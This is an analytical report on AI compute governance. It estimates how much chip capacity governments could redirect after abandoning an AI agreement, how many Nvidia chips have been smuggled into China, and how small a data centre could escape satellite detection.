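Rented chips also differ in who controls them. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* points out that ByteDance's chips stay in Malaysia and are used there. ByteDance can choose what to run on them for as long as the lease lasts, but the Chinese government has no authority over the building. Washington has some leverage even outside its jurisdiction. In 2024 it made G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, sell its stakes in Chinese companies to keep its access to Nvidia chips. Most of the rented million therefore doesn't belong in an estimate of what Beijing could redirect after walking out of an agreement.

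### How quickly capacity could change use

In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, its older data centre near Memphis, to Anthropic. The site has about 280,000 H100e, and Epoch AI assumes that SpaceX's own AI laboratory had been using all of it. Anthropic was using it by September, so a willing owner and a paying tenant can reassign a site of this size within a few months. Switching it between jobs under the same user should take less time. In 100 days, Colossus 1 could perform just under 10^27 operations at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, so redirecting a single site would be enough to exceed nearly every numerical threshold.

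Contracts determine who can switch chips from inference to training. Cloud contracts for large customers typically run for five years, during which the customer can usually move its chips between the two uses. But Epoch AI notes that a developer may be unable to reassign chips to research when a cloud company uses them to host and sell the developer's models. It adds that how these chips are counted could change its estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10% to 25%. An owner who wants rented chips back has to wait for the contract to end, negotiate or break it.

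A company faces no such obstacle with chips that it owns and uses itself. Meta's recommender systems use about half of its working fleet, or around 800,000 H100e, and its management could reassign that capacity to its AI lab. Some of these chips are presumably suitable for large-scale training, because the larger recommender models are trained on thousands of chips. Reassigning them would reduce Meta's advertising revenue, which is over $200 billion a year.

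Customer demand makes switching expensive everywhere else too. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Anthropic is paying $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1 and part of its larger neighbour. At that rate, a 100-day run on the same capacity would use $4.1 billion worth of computing. That cost would deter a profit-seeking company, but not necessarily a government that believed it was in a race.

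Because of the size and layout of clusters, one training run can use fewer chips than the total number suggests. In late 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training frontier models. The largest run it disclosed the following year, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s, less than 5% of the compute Meta owned at the end of 2024. Engineers can link more chips than that, but a data centre laid out for inference may need new network equipment first, and installing it could take longer than any legal or commercial step in redirecting the chips.

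Power matters less for chips that stay where they are, because an operating data centre already has its supply. It becomes a constraint when somebody wants to bring chips from many sites together in one place, or to use chips that haven't been installed yet.

The last requirement is the authority to redirect the chips. A developer can redirect the capacity it rents, and an owner can redirect the capacity it hasn't rented out. Only a government could order several competitors to pool their capacity, and only within its own territory.

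### Pooling a whole country's chips

The most ambitious published estimate of such pooling comes from *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2 July 2025). Berg and Ho imagined a US government project that consolidates private AI compute and spends as large a share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. They assumed ample money and political support, and they weren't studying a breach of any rule. Their result is useful here as an upper limit on what open redirection could achieve.

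Berg and Ho calculated the compute in two ways, one of which starts from spending. At the peak of Apollo, the United States spent 0.8% of its national income on NASA, and the same share today would be $244 billion a year. They assume three years of spending at that level, with 80% going to hardware and chip speed per dollar improving by 30% a year. Running all of that hardware for 100 days in 8-bit arithmetic, at 40% utilisation, gives 1.2 × 10^29 operations.

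The other calculation extends the trend in Nvidia's sales. Berg and Ho valued the AI hardware already in the United States at $99 billion, after depreciation, and projected purchases of about $230 billion a year. By the end of 2027 the country would have about 27 million H100e. They write that running all of it for 100 days would perform about 3 × 10^29 operations, about 750 times the compute of Grok 3, which they took to be the largest model at the time.

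That total looks somewhat high. With 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, 27 million H100e would perform about 1.8 × 10^29 operations in 100 days, which agrees with the 2 × 10^29 that Berg and Ho give in their introduction. The run would need about 65% utilisation to reach 3 × 10^29, which is above the range that Erben and colleagues report for language models. At 16-bit precision the total would be about 9 × 10^28. These differences are small next to an increase of several hundredfold, but they show how much utilisation and precision can change the estimate for the same number of chips.

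The power estimate is a bigger problem. Berg and Ho put the requirement at 7.4 gigawatts, about the capacity of the world's largest nuclear plant, and conclude that power would not hold the project back. They seem to have reduced the chips' power in proportion to the 40% utilisation. A chip that does 40% of its peak arithmetic can still draw most of its peak power, and without that reduction the requirement is 18.5 gigawatts. Epoch AI's later work gives a similar figure. A GB200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, needs about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100e, so 27 million H100e would need about 22 gigawatts. Supplying that much power to one site by 2027 would be very hard. A government could instead use the chips in their existing data centres, but it would then have to train one model across dozens of sites.

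The forecast number of chips, on the other hand, still looks sound. If 72% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, as Epoch AI estimates, about 14 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 are there. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the American total would pass 27 million before the end of 2026, a year earlier than Berg and Ho expected. Part of the difference is that they left out Google's and Amazon's chips. Nvidia's chips alone would reach 27 million around the middle of 2027.

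Redirection could begin with chips that are already running, whereas building up to 27 million would take years. If the same 72% share applies to the 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025, 11.5 million were in the United States. On Berg and Ho's assumptions, those chips could perform about 8 × 10^28 operations in 100 days. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling existing chips would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. The newer figures suggest five to seven times, since OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e out of an American total of 9 to 11.5 million.

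No government could reach these totals quickly. Berg and Ho warn that such a large jump would require a series of smaller test runs, which take time, and that a war over Taiwan might cut off the supply of chips. Pooling would also stop nearly all other uses of AI chips. At the contract prices Epoch AI reports for 2025, roughly $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour, 100 days on 27 million H100e is worth between $84 billion and $104 billion. A government in breach of an agreement would more likely take only a few of the best-connected sites.

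### Capacity that builds up under an agreement

How much a government could redirect also depends on when an agreement breaks down. In its scenario *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a US-China deal called Plan A. The deal would pause progress in AI software from about 2030 but let the number of chips keep growing. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson objects that the accumulated chips would allow a much faster race if the deal failed.

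His argument uses the AI Futures Project's own numbers. Total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The group estimates that each tenfold increase in compute speeds up an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, about fivefold. If the deal collapsed in 2033, after two tenfold increases, the explosion would be about 25 times faster, so one that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks. By 2040, after four tenfold increases, it would be about 600 times faster and take about a day.

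The fivefold figure is speculative, and no observations justify extending it over a 10,000-fold increase. But the objection doesn't depend entirely on that figure. With 100 times as many chips, a run that now takes 100 days could in principle finish in one day, if the network allowed it. The other parties to the agreement would then have less time to respond.

The AI Futures Project's plan deliberately lets compute grow. Software ideas leak to secret projects but chips mostly don't, so a large legal stock of chips keeps a secret project small by comparison. The group also accepts that limiting chips instead of software would answer Davidson's objection and might be easier to enforce. A growing legal stock makes undeclared compute less important but open redirection more dangerous, and which effect matters more depends on whether the parties are more likely to cheat or to quit the agreement.

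Plan A calls its protection against quitting "mutually assured compute destruction". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, describes it as part of the Plan A group's answer to Davidson. In the podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*, Thomas Larson and Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, discuss why it puts American data centres in Mongolia, presumably so that China could destroy them if the United States broke the deal. The other side would have to act quickly. It would have time to confirm a breach and decide what to do if an intelligence explosion took a year, but might not if the explosion took a day.

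One quantitative model of military strikes on data centres suggests that redirecting compute would also weaken the threat of such strikes. It takes the growth of world compute from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which projected 100 million H100e by December 2027, and uses Epoch AI's data on individual clusters to divide the total between countries and then between sites. China starts with about 14% of the world's compute and falls to 9% by the time of the strike, because the model assumes that governments partly close off imports, smuggling and foreign rentals. It also assumes that the country under attack gives 90% of its surviving chips to its leading developer in the same month as the attack, for research and training only. In a scenario that combines strikes on the largest data centres with strikes on chip factories, this transfer nearly cancels the delay caused by the strikes.

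## How many chips have been diverted past export controls

Open redirection uses chips that their owners bought legally, but other chips have left legal sales channels. The best-measured case is smuggling into China, which American prosecutors and several news organisations have investigated for years. Nobody can count the smuggled chips directly, so analysts start from known cases and estimate how many more went undetected.

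Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed estimate so far, puts the total diverted by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's, excluding compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of China's compute at the low end of the range and more than half at the high end.

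### The known cases

Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips from two kinds of evidence. Evidence of *diversion*, mostly from indictments and investigative reporting, shows chips leaving the legal supply chain outside China. Evidence of *resale* comes from the market inside China, where reporters have interviewed sellers and looked at sales contracts. A smuggled chip has to leave the supply chain and then be sold, so each kind of evidence gives a separate estimate of the same total.

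Epoch AI lists twelve diversion cases from 2024 and 2025, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two of the cases account for almost nine-tenths of the H100e.

The larger, at 141,000 H100e, involves Supermicro, an American company that builds Nvidia's chips into servers. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people connected with Supermicro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of technology to China. The indictment alleges that most of the servers went to China, but it specifies only $510 million worth that arrived there. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that one of the three has pleaded guilty and that the company is not a defendant. Supermicro's co-founder has pleaded not guilty, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. The guilty plea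 makes it hard to doubt that diversion took place, but how much of the $2.5 billion worth of technology reached China is still uncertain.

The other large case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Journalists reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000, most of them Blackwells, as 111,000 H100e. Some of these may never have gone to China. A letter from Senator Cotton's office cites a report that US officials found controlled chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data centre, and a count of servers could miss imported chips that are awaiting installation. Raj reports in *Explained* that the United States put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist in November 2026 because of the risk of diversion, which is a lower standard than proof. The company denies wrongdoing.

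The other ten cases range from about 10,000 H100s down to six chips that a college student carried. Epoch AI leaves out attempts known to have failed. In a Florida case that Fortune (2026) describes, for example, 400 A100s (the H100's predecessor) reached China and police stopped two other shipments. Epoch AI counts only the 400, which equal 126 H100e.

### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI allows for chips that never reached China, discounts for false or exaggerated reports, and then divides by the share of smuggling that it thinks has come to light:

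**H100e diverted = H100e alleged × share that reached China × accuracy of the reports ÷ share of diversion detected**

Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of Supermicro's $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China, and that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 chips did. It also assumes that the reports are about 80% accurate overall and that about 25% of diverted chips were detected. With middle values throughout, discounting the 282,000 alleged H100e for doubtful reports leaves about 150,000, and adjusting for undetected chips raises the total to about 600,000. Epoch AI's Monte Carlo simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

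The detection rate accounts for nearly all of that width. With the other values held at their central estimates, a rate of 10% gives 1.5 million H100e and a rate of 80% gives 190,000, which is almost the simulation's full range. There is little direct evidence for the rate, so Epoch AI bases its estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). It expects investigators to detect more of this trade than of some other illicit flows, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. It gives the range as 10–80% in the main text but 10–60% in a footnote. A 60% ceiling would raise the low end of the rough calculation to about 250,000 H100e.

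Dividing by a single detection rate also assumes that undetected smuggling resembles detected smuggling. At a rate of 25%, there would be about six more undetected operations the size of Supermicro's or Megaspeed's, or a very large number of small ones. If large operations are easier to detect, which seems likely, the true total is probably lower than this estimate.

Prosecutors have brought new cases since April. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) covers charges against the owner of a California computer company over more than $300 million of servers. The Straits Times dates the alleged shipments to 2023 and 2024, so they went unreported for about two years. One purchase order in the case was for 27 H100 servers at a total of $7.6 million. Such servers usually hold eight chips, so each chip cost about $35,000, and $300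 million would buy roughly 8,500 H100s. Some of the chips were A100s, which would lower the total in H100 equivalents.

China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in August in connection with 130 servers containing Nvidia B300 chips. At eight chips per server and about 2.5 H100e per chip, that would be another 2,600 H100e, though some or all of these servers may have moved after 2025.

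Together the two cases would add at most about 4% to Epoch AI's list. That is not much if three-quarters of the smuggling is still hidden, but a few months is too short to test that. In the Supermicro case, the public indictment came long after the US government put a hold on shipments to the suspected buyer.

### The market inside China

The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11. Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024. For 2025, when fewer reports gave a number, it widens the range to between 20 and 200.

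Sales per seller are much less certain, ranging from 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The estimate for 2024 is 200,000 chips in total, although multiplying the middle values, about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, gives only 120,000. The estimate is higher because a few very large sellers raise the average to about 2,700 chips. It therefore depends heavily on the number of very large sellers, and reporters have described only a few.

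One seller is Gate of the Era, which the *Financial Times* linked to almost $400 million in sales in 2025. The newspaper put the total trade in diverted chips at over $1 billion between April and July that year, when the United States stopped exports of even the weakened H20. Epoch AI allows for larger sellers during those months, at a rate of up to about 40,000 chips a year.

Some buyers import chips without going through these sellers. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through the open market and scales up its estimate to include the rest. This gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100e smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

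The same chips can appear in both kinds of evidence. The *Financial Times* repeatedly mentioned Supermicro servers, and Epoch AI can't tell how many of these were the servers in the indictment. This overlap doesn't inflate the total, because Epoch AI averages the two estimates instead of adding them. Double counting within the list of diversion cases would be more serious, and would occur if Megaspeed were the unnamed buyer in the Supermicro indictment. Epoch AI thinks they are different companies because reporting names other suppliers for Megaspeed.

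Epoch AI gives the diversion estimate more weight in the average because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined range of 290,000 to 1.6 million is narrower than the resale range, and its low end is higher than that of either estimate. Averaging narrows a range like this when the errors in the two estimates are independent, but these errors may not be, because both estimates draw on journalists' investigations. Epoch AI also considers it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100e. That looks too confident, since the low end of its own diversion model is 180,000.

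### The estimate for 2024

In an earlier report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, June 2025). Their estimate is not directly comparable to Epoch AI's 660,000, because it counts chips of any model in one year, while Epoch AI's total is in H100e and covers two years. Epoch AI has put the main estimates on a common basis. ChinaTalk's figure is for 2025 and builds on the CNAS estimate.

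| Median estimate | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 | – | 169,000 |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 | – | 159,000 |
| 2025, chips | – | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| 2025, H100e | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |

For 2024, Epoch AI's estimate is about 25% higher than CNAS's in number of chips and about 50% higher in H100 equivalents. The gap is larger in H100 equivalents because Epoch AI assumes that 83% of the chips were Hoppers and fewer were the weaker A100s, while CNAS assumes that about 67% were Hoppers. Both gaps are small compared with the uncertainty, since CNAS's 90% range for 2024 runs from 17,000 to 772,000 chips. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips were Blackwells.

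The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three depend partly on the same count of about 70 sellers. Epoch AI's resale model takes its number of sellers in 2024 and most of its sales per seller from CNAS.

In their CNAS report, Grunewald and Fist modelled two routes for diverting chips. In the first, many small sellers divert them. In the second, one to ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips and pass on at least 40% of them. They gave a 75% chance that only the small sellers mattered in 2024, a 20% chance that both routes did, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong. The two largest cases in Epoch AI's list both involve bulk purchases by a single company, so they may have given bulk orders too little weight, at least as a guide to 2025.

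Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for servers and 75 for single cards. The listings that stated the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for single cards. Multiplying those averages by the total number of listings gives about 100,000 H100s on sale in December 2024. However, some listings were probably fake, and large deals are unlikely to appear on such sites. Grunewald and Fist treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

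CNAS also estimated that smuggled chips provided between 1% and 40% of the training capacity that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%, and between 1% and 30% of the inference capacity, with a median of 6%. The inference share is lower because China also acquired H20s legally, and these add more to inference capacity than to training capacity. Grunewald and Fist assume that an H20 achieves 60% utilisation in training and 80% in inference, while an H100 achieves 40% and 12%. An H20 has about 15% of the peak speed of an H100, so on these assumptions it does as much inference as an H100 but less than a quarter as much training.

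These shares aren't comparable with Epoch AI's figure of a third, which is a share of China's whole stock at the end of 2025. CNAS's denominator is also unusually large because it includes 750,000 to 1.1 million Huawei chips that could be made from silicon produced in Taiwan. Epoch AI later estimated Huawei's total output through 2025 at 710,000 H100 equivalents.

These estimates cover only China. Grunewald and Fist cite a Bloomberg report that nearly 9,000 restricted AI chips reached Russia through an Indian company in six months.

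### What trade and procurement records contain

C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, searched official records for individual chips and found at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutions bought between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. At the universities' average price of $30,000 per chip, those shipments would contain about 450 chips. The combined total is roughly 500 chips, about a thousandth of the 466,000 in Epoch AI's median estimate.

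C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. The procurement search covers only about six months, and C4ADS counted only chips that the documents name, although many contracts bundle chips with other equipment. The search also found only public institutions, while private companies probably buy far more chips and have no obvious reason to publish their purchases in government records. A count like this can't confirm or refute an estimate in the hundreds of thousands.

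C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* is more useful as evidence of who the buyers are. It describes a state-owned research institute that bought four A100s for a communications platform. Shanghai Maritime University issued a tender for two A800s (a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China) and ten gaming cards to help run a container terminal by remote control. C4ADS and the *New York Times* had earlier reviewed more than 100,000 documents and found larger organisations among the buyers, including some that the United States has blacklisted for supporting China's military.

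### A forecast that was too low

Analysts had expected much less smuggling. In early October 2023, Grunewald and Aird (2023) thought that only hundreds of restricted chips would reach China that year. Their report *AI chip smuggling into China*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, also forecast that smugglers could bring in 5,500 chips in 2025, with a 95% range of 150 to 200,000. The forecast assumed that people linked to China would try to smuggle on a large scale and that nobody would introduce new countermeasures.

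Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 chips, about fifty times the central forecast of 5,500. Both this and ChinaTalk's estimate of 216,000 are above the top of the forecast's range. Epoch AI's own range begins at 110,000, so the actual number may still have fallen within the forecast's range. But the central forecast was clearly too low. Public allegations alone cover about 157,000 chips over two years, and even a large discount for false reports would leave many times 5,500.

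Part of the explanation is that the United States tightened its controls, which gave buyers more reason to turn to smugglers. Later in October 2023 it extended the controls to the A800 and H800, which Chinese companies had been able to buy legally, and in 2025 it restricted the H20 for a time. Grunewald and Aird had also lowered their numbers because they expected smuggling to be harder in practice than it seems from outside. Grunewald and Fist raised the expected figure in a CNAS paper later in October 2023, giving a 50% chance of more than 12,500 chips in 2024 if smugglers made a concerted effort. Their 2025 estimate for 2024 was eleven times as high.

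### From smuggled chips to a training run

If one actor had all 660,000 H100e in a single well-linked cluster, it could perform about 2 × 10^27 operations in 100 days at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, about twice the highest proposed threshold. But known sales suggest the chips are spread over many buyers. One seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and the largest individual orders that CNAS lists are for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. With 4,800 H100s, a buyer could perform about 1.7 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, which is above the EU's threshold and well above the strictest proposed ban.

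A single developer could hold a larger concentration of diverted chips. The $510 million worth of servers that the Supermicro indictment traces to China would be about 29,000 H100e at Epoch AI's ratio of chips to dollars. With all of them, a developer could perform about 10^26 operations in 100 days. No public evidence shows that one developer received them all, and prosecutors allege that the scheme relied on a network of brokers.

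No source measures how much of the smuggled stock its owners use for training. The CNAS percentages describe only what the chips could add to each kind of capacity. There is some reason to expect a good deal of training, because the H20 is a reasonable substitute for an H100 at inference but a poor one for training, so a company with both would do best to train on the H100s. But a container terminal or a university running a medical system may never train a large model.

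The hardware used to train Chinese models is also unreliable evidence of smuggling. Grunewald and Fist found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China were trained on Chinese chips. Some of the others were trained on American chips that were legal when they were bought, such as the H800s DeepSeek used to train V3. More recently, Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, reports a former OpenAI researcher's claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwells. Even if he is right, the companies could have rented the chips abroad. Singh cites an IFP estimate that such remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's smuggling total excludes this compute, which new American rules restrict from 19 November 2026.

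Chips that reach China in violation of American export controls may be easy to find there, because Chinese law doesn't prohibit selling them and state universities name them in procurement documents. Under a treaty that capped training runs, the Chinese government could look for these chips and declare them, and inspectors could then monitor them like any others. If the government left them undeclared, it could use them for a large secret run only by gathering enough of them in buildings that inspectors would not find, or by training across many small sites.

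## How large a data centre could stay undeclared

Nearly all the electricity a data centre draws becomes heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is usually visible from above. In satellite images, Epoch AI distinguishes AI data centres from warehouses and factories mainly by their cooling units, which have large fans and stand beside the building or on its roof. It also looks for a row of backup diesel generators and an electrical substation. Analysts use such signs to judge how large a site could be before somebody noticed it.

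Cooling equipment also gives a rough measure of a site's size. Epoch AI estimates cooling capacity from features such as the number and diameter of the fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. At a Google data centre in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. But misidentifying the type of equipment can ruin the estimate. When Epoch AI mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, its model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building that size.

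A sign's usefulness also depends on who has to cooperate. Wasil and colleagues sort ten verification methods into those that need little or no access to the suspected country, those that need its approval, and those that depend on rules about hardware. Satellites can photograph a country without its consent. Aircraft can see details a few centimetres across and view a building from the side, but they need access to the airspace, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. Electricity records can show a load that stays high day and night, but only if the utility hands them over. Satellites are therefore the main tool for a physical search when the government is unwilling to cooperate.

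### How much power the chips need

Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100e with about 10 MW. An Nvidia server with eight H100s can draw 10.2 kW, so 10,000 H100s would need nearly 13 MW before cooling. Pilz and Heim (2023), in *Compute at Scale*, use the same server to estimate that a typical new data centre of 20 MW could host about 16,000 H100s. They call this a simplified estimate, and it leaves no power for cooling, which they say takes 10–30% of the supply.

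Newer chips need less power for the same speed. According to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, Colossus 2 in Memphis has 946 MW of power for its computing equipment and 1.1 million H100e, or 0.85 kW per H100e. At that ratio, 10,000 H100e need 8.5 MW, so 10 MW is a reasonable round estimate.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an improvement in chip performance per watt of about 1.6-fold a year. If that continues, a site limited to 10 MW could hold about 2.5 times as much compute in two years as it can today. The visible signs of a data centre depend on its power use and heat, so a search that always finds sites above 10 MW would still miss more compute each year, provided the hidden site could get new chips.

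### The signs at four sizes

Pilz and Heim estimated how many data centres of each size exist, with 70% confidence intervals. The last column below shows how much computation a site of each size could perform in 100 days at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation.

| Size of site, H100e | Approximate power | Data centres worldwide above that power, 2023 | Training FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
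| 100,000 | 100 MW | 110 to 225 | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | no direct estimate | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | 3.5 × 10^23 |

These counts are probably too low now. Pilz and Heim relied on public data that mostly cover smaller companies and shared facilities in the United States and Europe, and they warn that their findings may not fully apply to China. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* (2025) reports that hyperscale companies alone had 1,136 large data centres at the end of 2024, twice as many as five years earlier. Synergy doesn't use a 10 MW cut-off, so the two counts don't cover exactly the same kinds of facilities.

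Koopmanschap and Barten say little about a site with *100,000 H100e*, except that it would be difficult to hide. It would draw 100 MW, on the scale of a city of 100,000 people, and few data centres are that large. But high power use alone would not identify it as an AI site, because cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power. The US government's energy statisticians have identified 137 of these mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Thermal images can show whether such a site is running. In *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, the satellite company SatVu says its image shows which chillers and transformers are active. Heat doesn't show what the chips are computing, so somebody would still have to check each candidate by other means.

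For a data centre of 10,000 H100e, Koopmanschap and Barten expect tall cooling towers on the ground or a large water-cooled chiller plant, both of which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. The building could be as small as 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building would stand out. A utility would also notice a steady 10 MW load, but this is less distinctive because smelters, chip factories, paper mills and large hospital campuses have similar loads.

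The cooling sign is also less dependable at this size than Koopmanschap and Barten's account suggests. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. A Trainium2 counts as roughly 0.65 H100e, so 20,000 of them equal about 13,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable, however, as chips pack more power into the same space.

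A site with *1,000 H100e* would more likely use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on a roof or a concrete pad. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices use the same equipment. Central chillers serve 3% of American commercial buildings, but those buildings contain 19% of the floorspace. Pilz and Heim give no count for data centres above 1 MW, so Koopmanschap and Barten use the pair's counts for 10 MW and 0.1 MW as bounds, which puts the number at roughly 1,325 to 30,000. Using the low end of the 10 MW count, it could be as low as 335. Even the upper figure leaves out hospitals and cold stores with a similar power draw.

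The equipment for 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and from outside its cooling looks like ordinary air conditioning. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings have packaged air-conditioning units. The site would draw about 100 kilowatts, which would not stand out among the country's millions of mid-size commercial electricity customers.

Other kinds of sensor don't help much with the smaller sites. Signals intelligence can pick up traffic that leaves a building, but the distinctive traffic of a training run stays on the internal network. Seismic and acoustic sensors have to be near the building, so they can help confirm a suspicion but not search a country.

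### Clymer's classifier

The evidence that satellites reliably find sites above 10 MW comes from a single classifier, which Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. In his notes, Clymer describes one of the smallest as a small university cluster.

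Four misses are weak evidence about small sites in general, because a classifier that finds half of such sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also had no missed site between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range. At 0.85 kilowatts per H100e, 3.2 MW is fewer than 4,000 H100e, so the smallest site that can be detected reliably might be well under 10,000 H100e.

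The perfect score above 10 MW is hard to interpret because Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many sites it covers. If the classifier had found 30 out of 30, the result would still be consistent with a true miss rate of almost 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 hits without a miss. The sites were also already known to be data centres, so the test didn't measure how well the classifier would find one that a government was trying to hide.

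A search of a whole country for data centres also produces false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of a million ordinary buildings, analysts would have 10,000 extra addresses to check. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend using satellite images as a first filter and confirming the results with other evidence. A second source can shorten the list considerably if its errors are independent of the first's. For example, few buildings that merely look like data centres will also draw 10 MW around the clock.

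### What Epoch AI's catalogue covers

Epoch AI combines satellite images with permits, news reports and company statements in a public catalogue of large AI data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an early figure, that the catalogue covered 15% of world compute. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as dating that figure to November 2025, the month the catalogue opened. By 16 September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* reported 44% coverage across 86 sites, and on 3 December the estimate was 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

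Most of the missing 85%, now 54%, is probably in ordinary commercial buildings that Epoch AI hasn't studied yet, so the gap is not a measure of hidden compute. Coverage tripled in about a year because Epoch AI examined more sites. It gives priority to the largest ones and mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. It also says that sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant share of AI compute.

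The catalogue is also a poor test of how well anyone could find a secret site. Its 96 data centres average 157 MW for computing equipment (15.1 GW in total), far above the sizes where detection becomes doubtful. Epoch AI often learns of a site from an announcement or a newspaper. It found Amazon's data centres in Mississippi after reading about them in the *New York Times*, then recognised the buildings because it had seen the same design in Indiana. Air-quality permits for diesel generators are another useful source, but local governments differ in what they publish.

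These sources cover much less outside the United States. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which charts Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites were Chinese and attributes this to the limits of what open sources can verify. China holds about a tenth of the world's AI compute by the estimates above, so the list is clearly incomplete. An intelligence agency presumably knows of more sites, but outsiders cannot tell how many.

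### Sites that someone hides on purpose

All the limits so far assume an operator who makes no effort to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities run this way are mostly detectable down to roughly 10,000 H100e, and that detection gets much worse below that. They think facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e "cannot be ruled out" if the operator deliberately hides them. Their rough upper bound for a single hidden cluster is about a million H100e, the amount left unaccounted for.

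They have several doubts about these numbers. The 10,000 figure rests on Clymer's analysis alone, which shows that sites of that size can be detected but not that smaller ones can't. More effort might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research doesn't reflect. They also say that active concealment is under-investigated and that the range for it is very uncertain.

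Scher and Thiergart similarly think that a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips if it already had the chips. With H100s, such a cluster would need about 6 MW, roughly as much power as 5,500 American homes use. They worry about sites this small because several might be used together to train one model. Their judgement is informed but untested, so its agreement with Koopmanschap and Barten adds only a little confidence.

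An analyst could reasonably put 10,000 to 100,000 H100e into the formula as the size of one hidden site. But saying that such a site "cannot be ruled out" doesn't give its probability, and nobody has published an estimate of how likely one is to stay hidden for the length of a training run. The range also applies to a single site and doesn't limit how many there could be.
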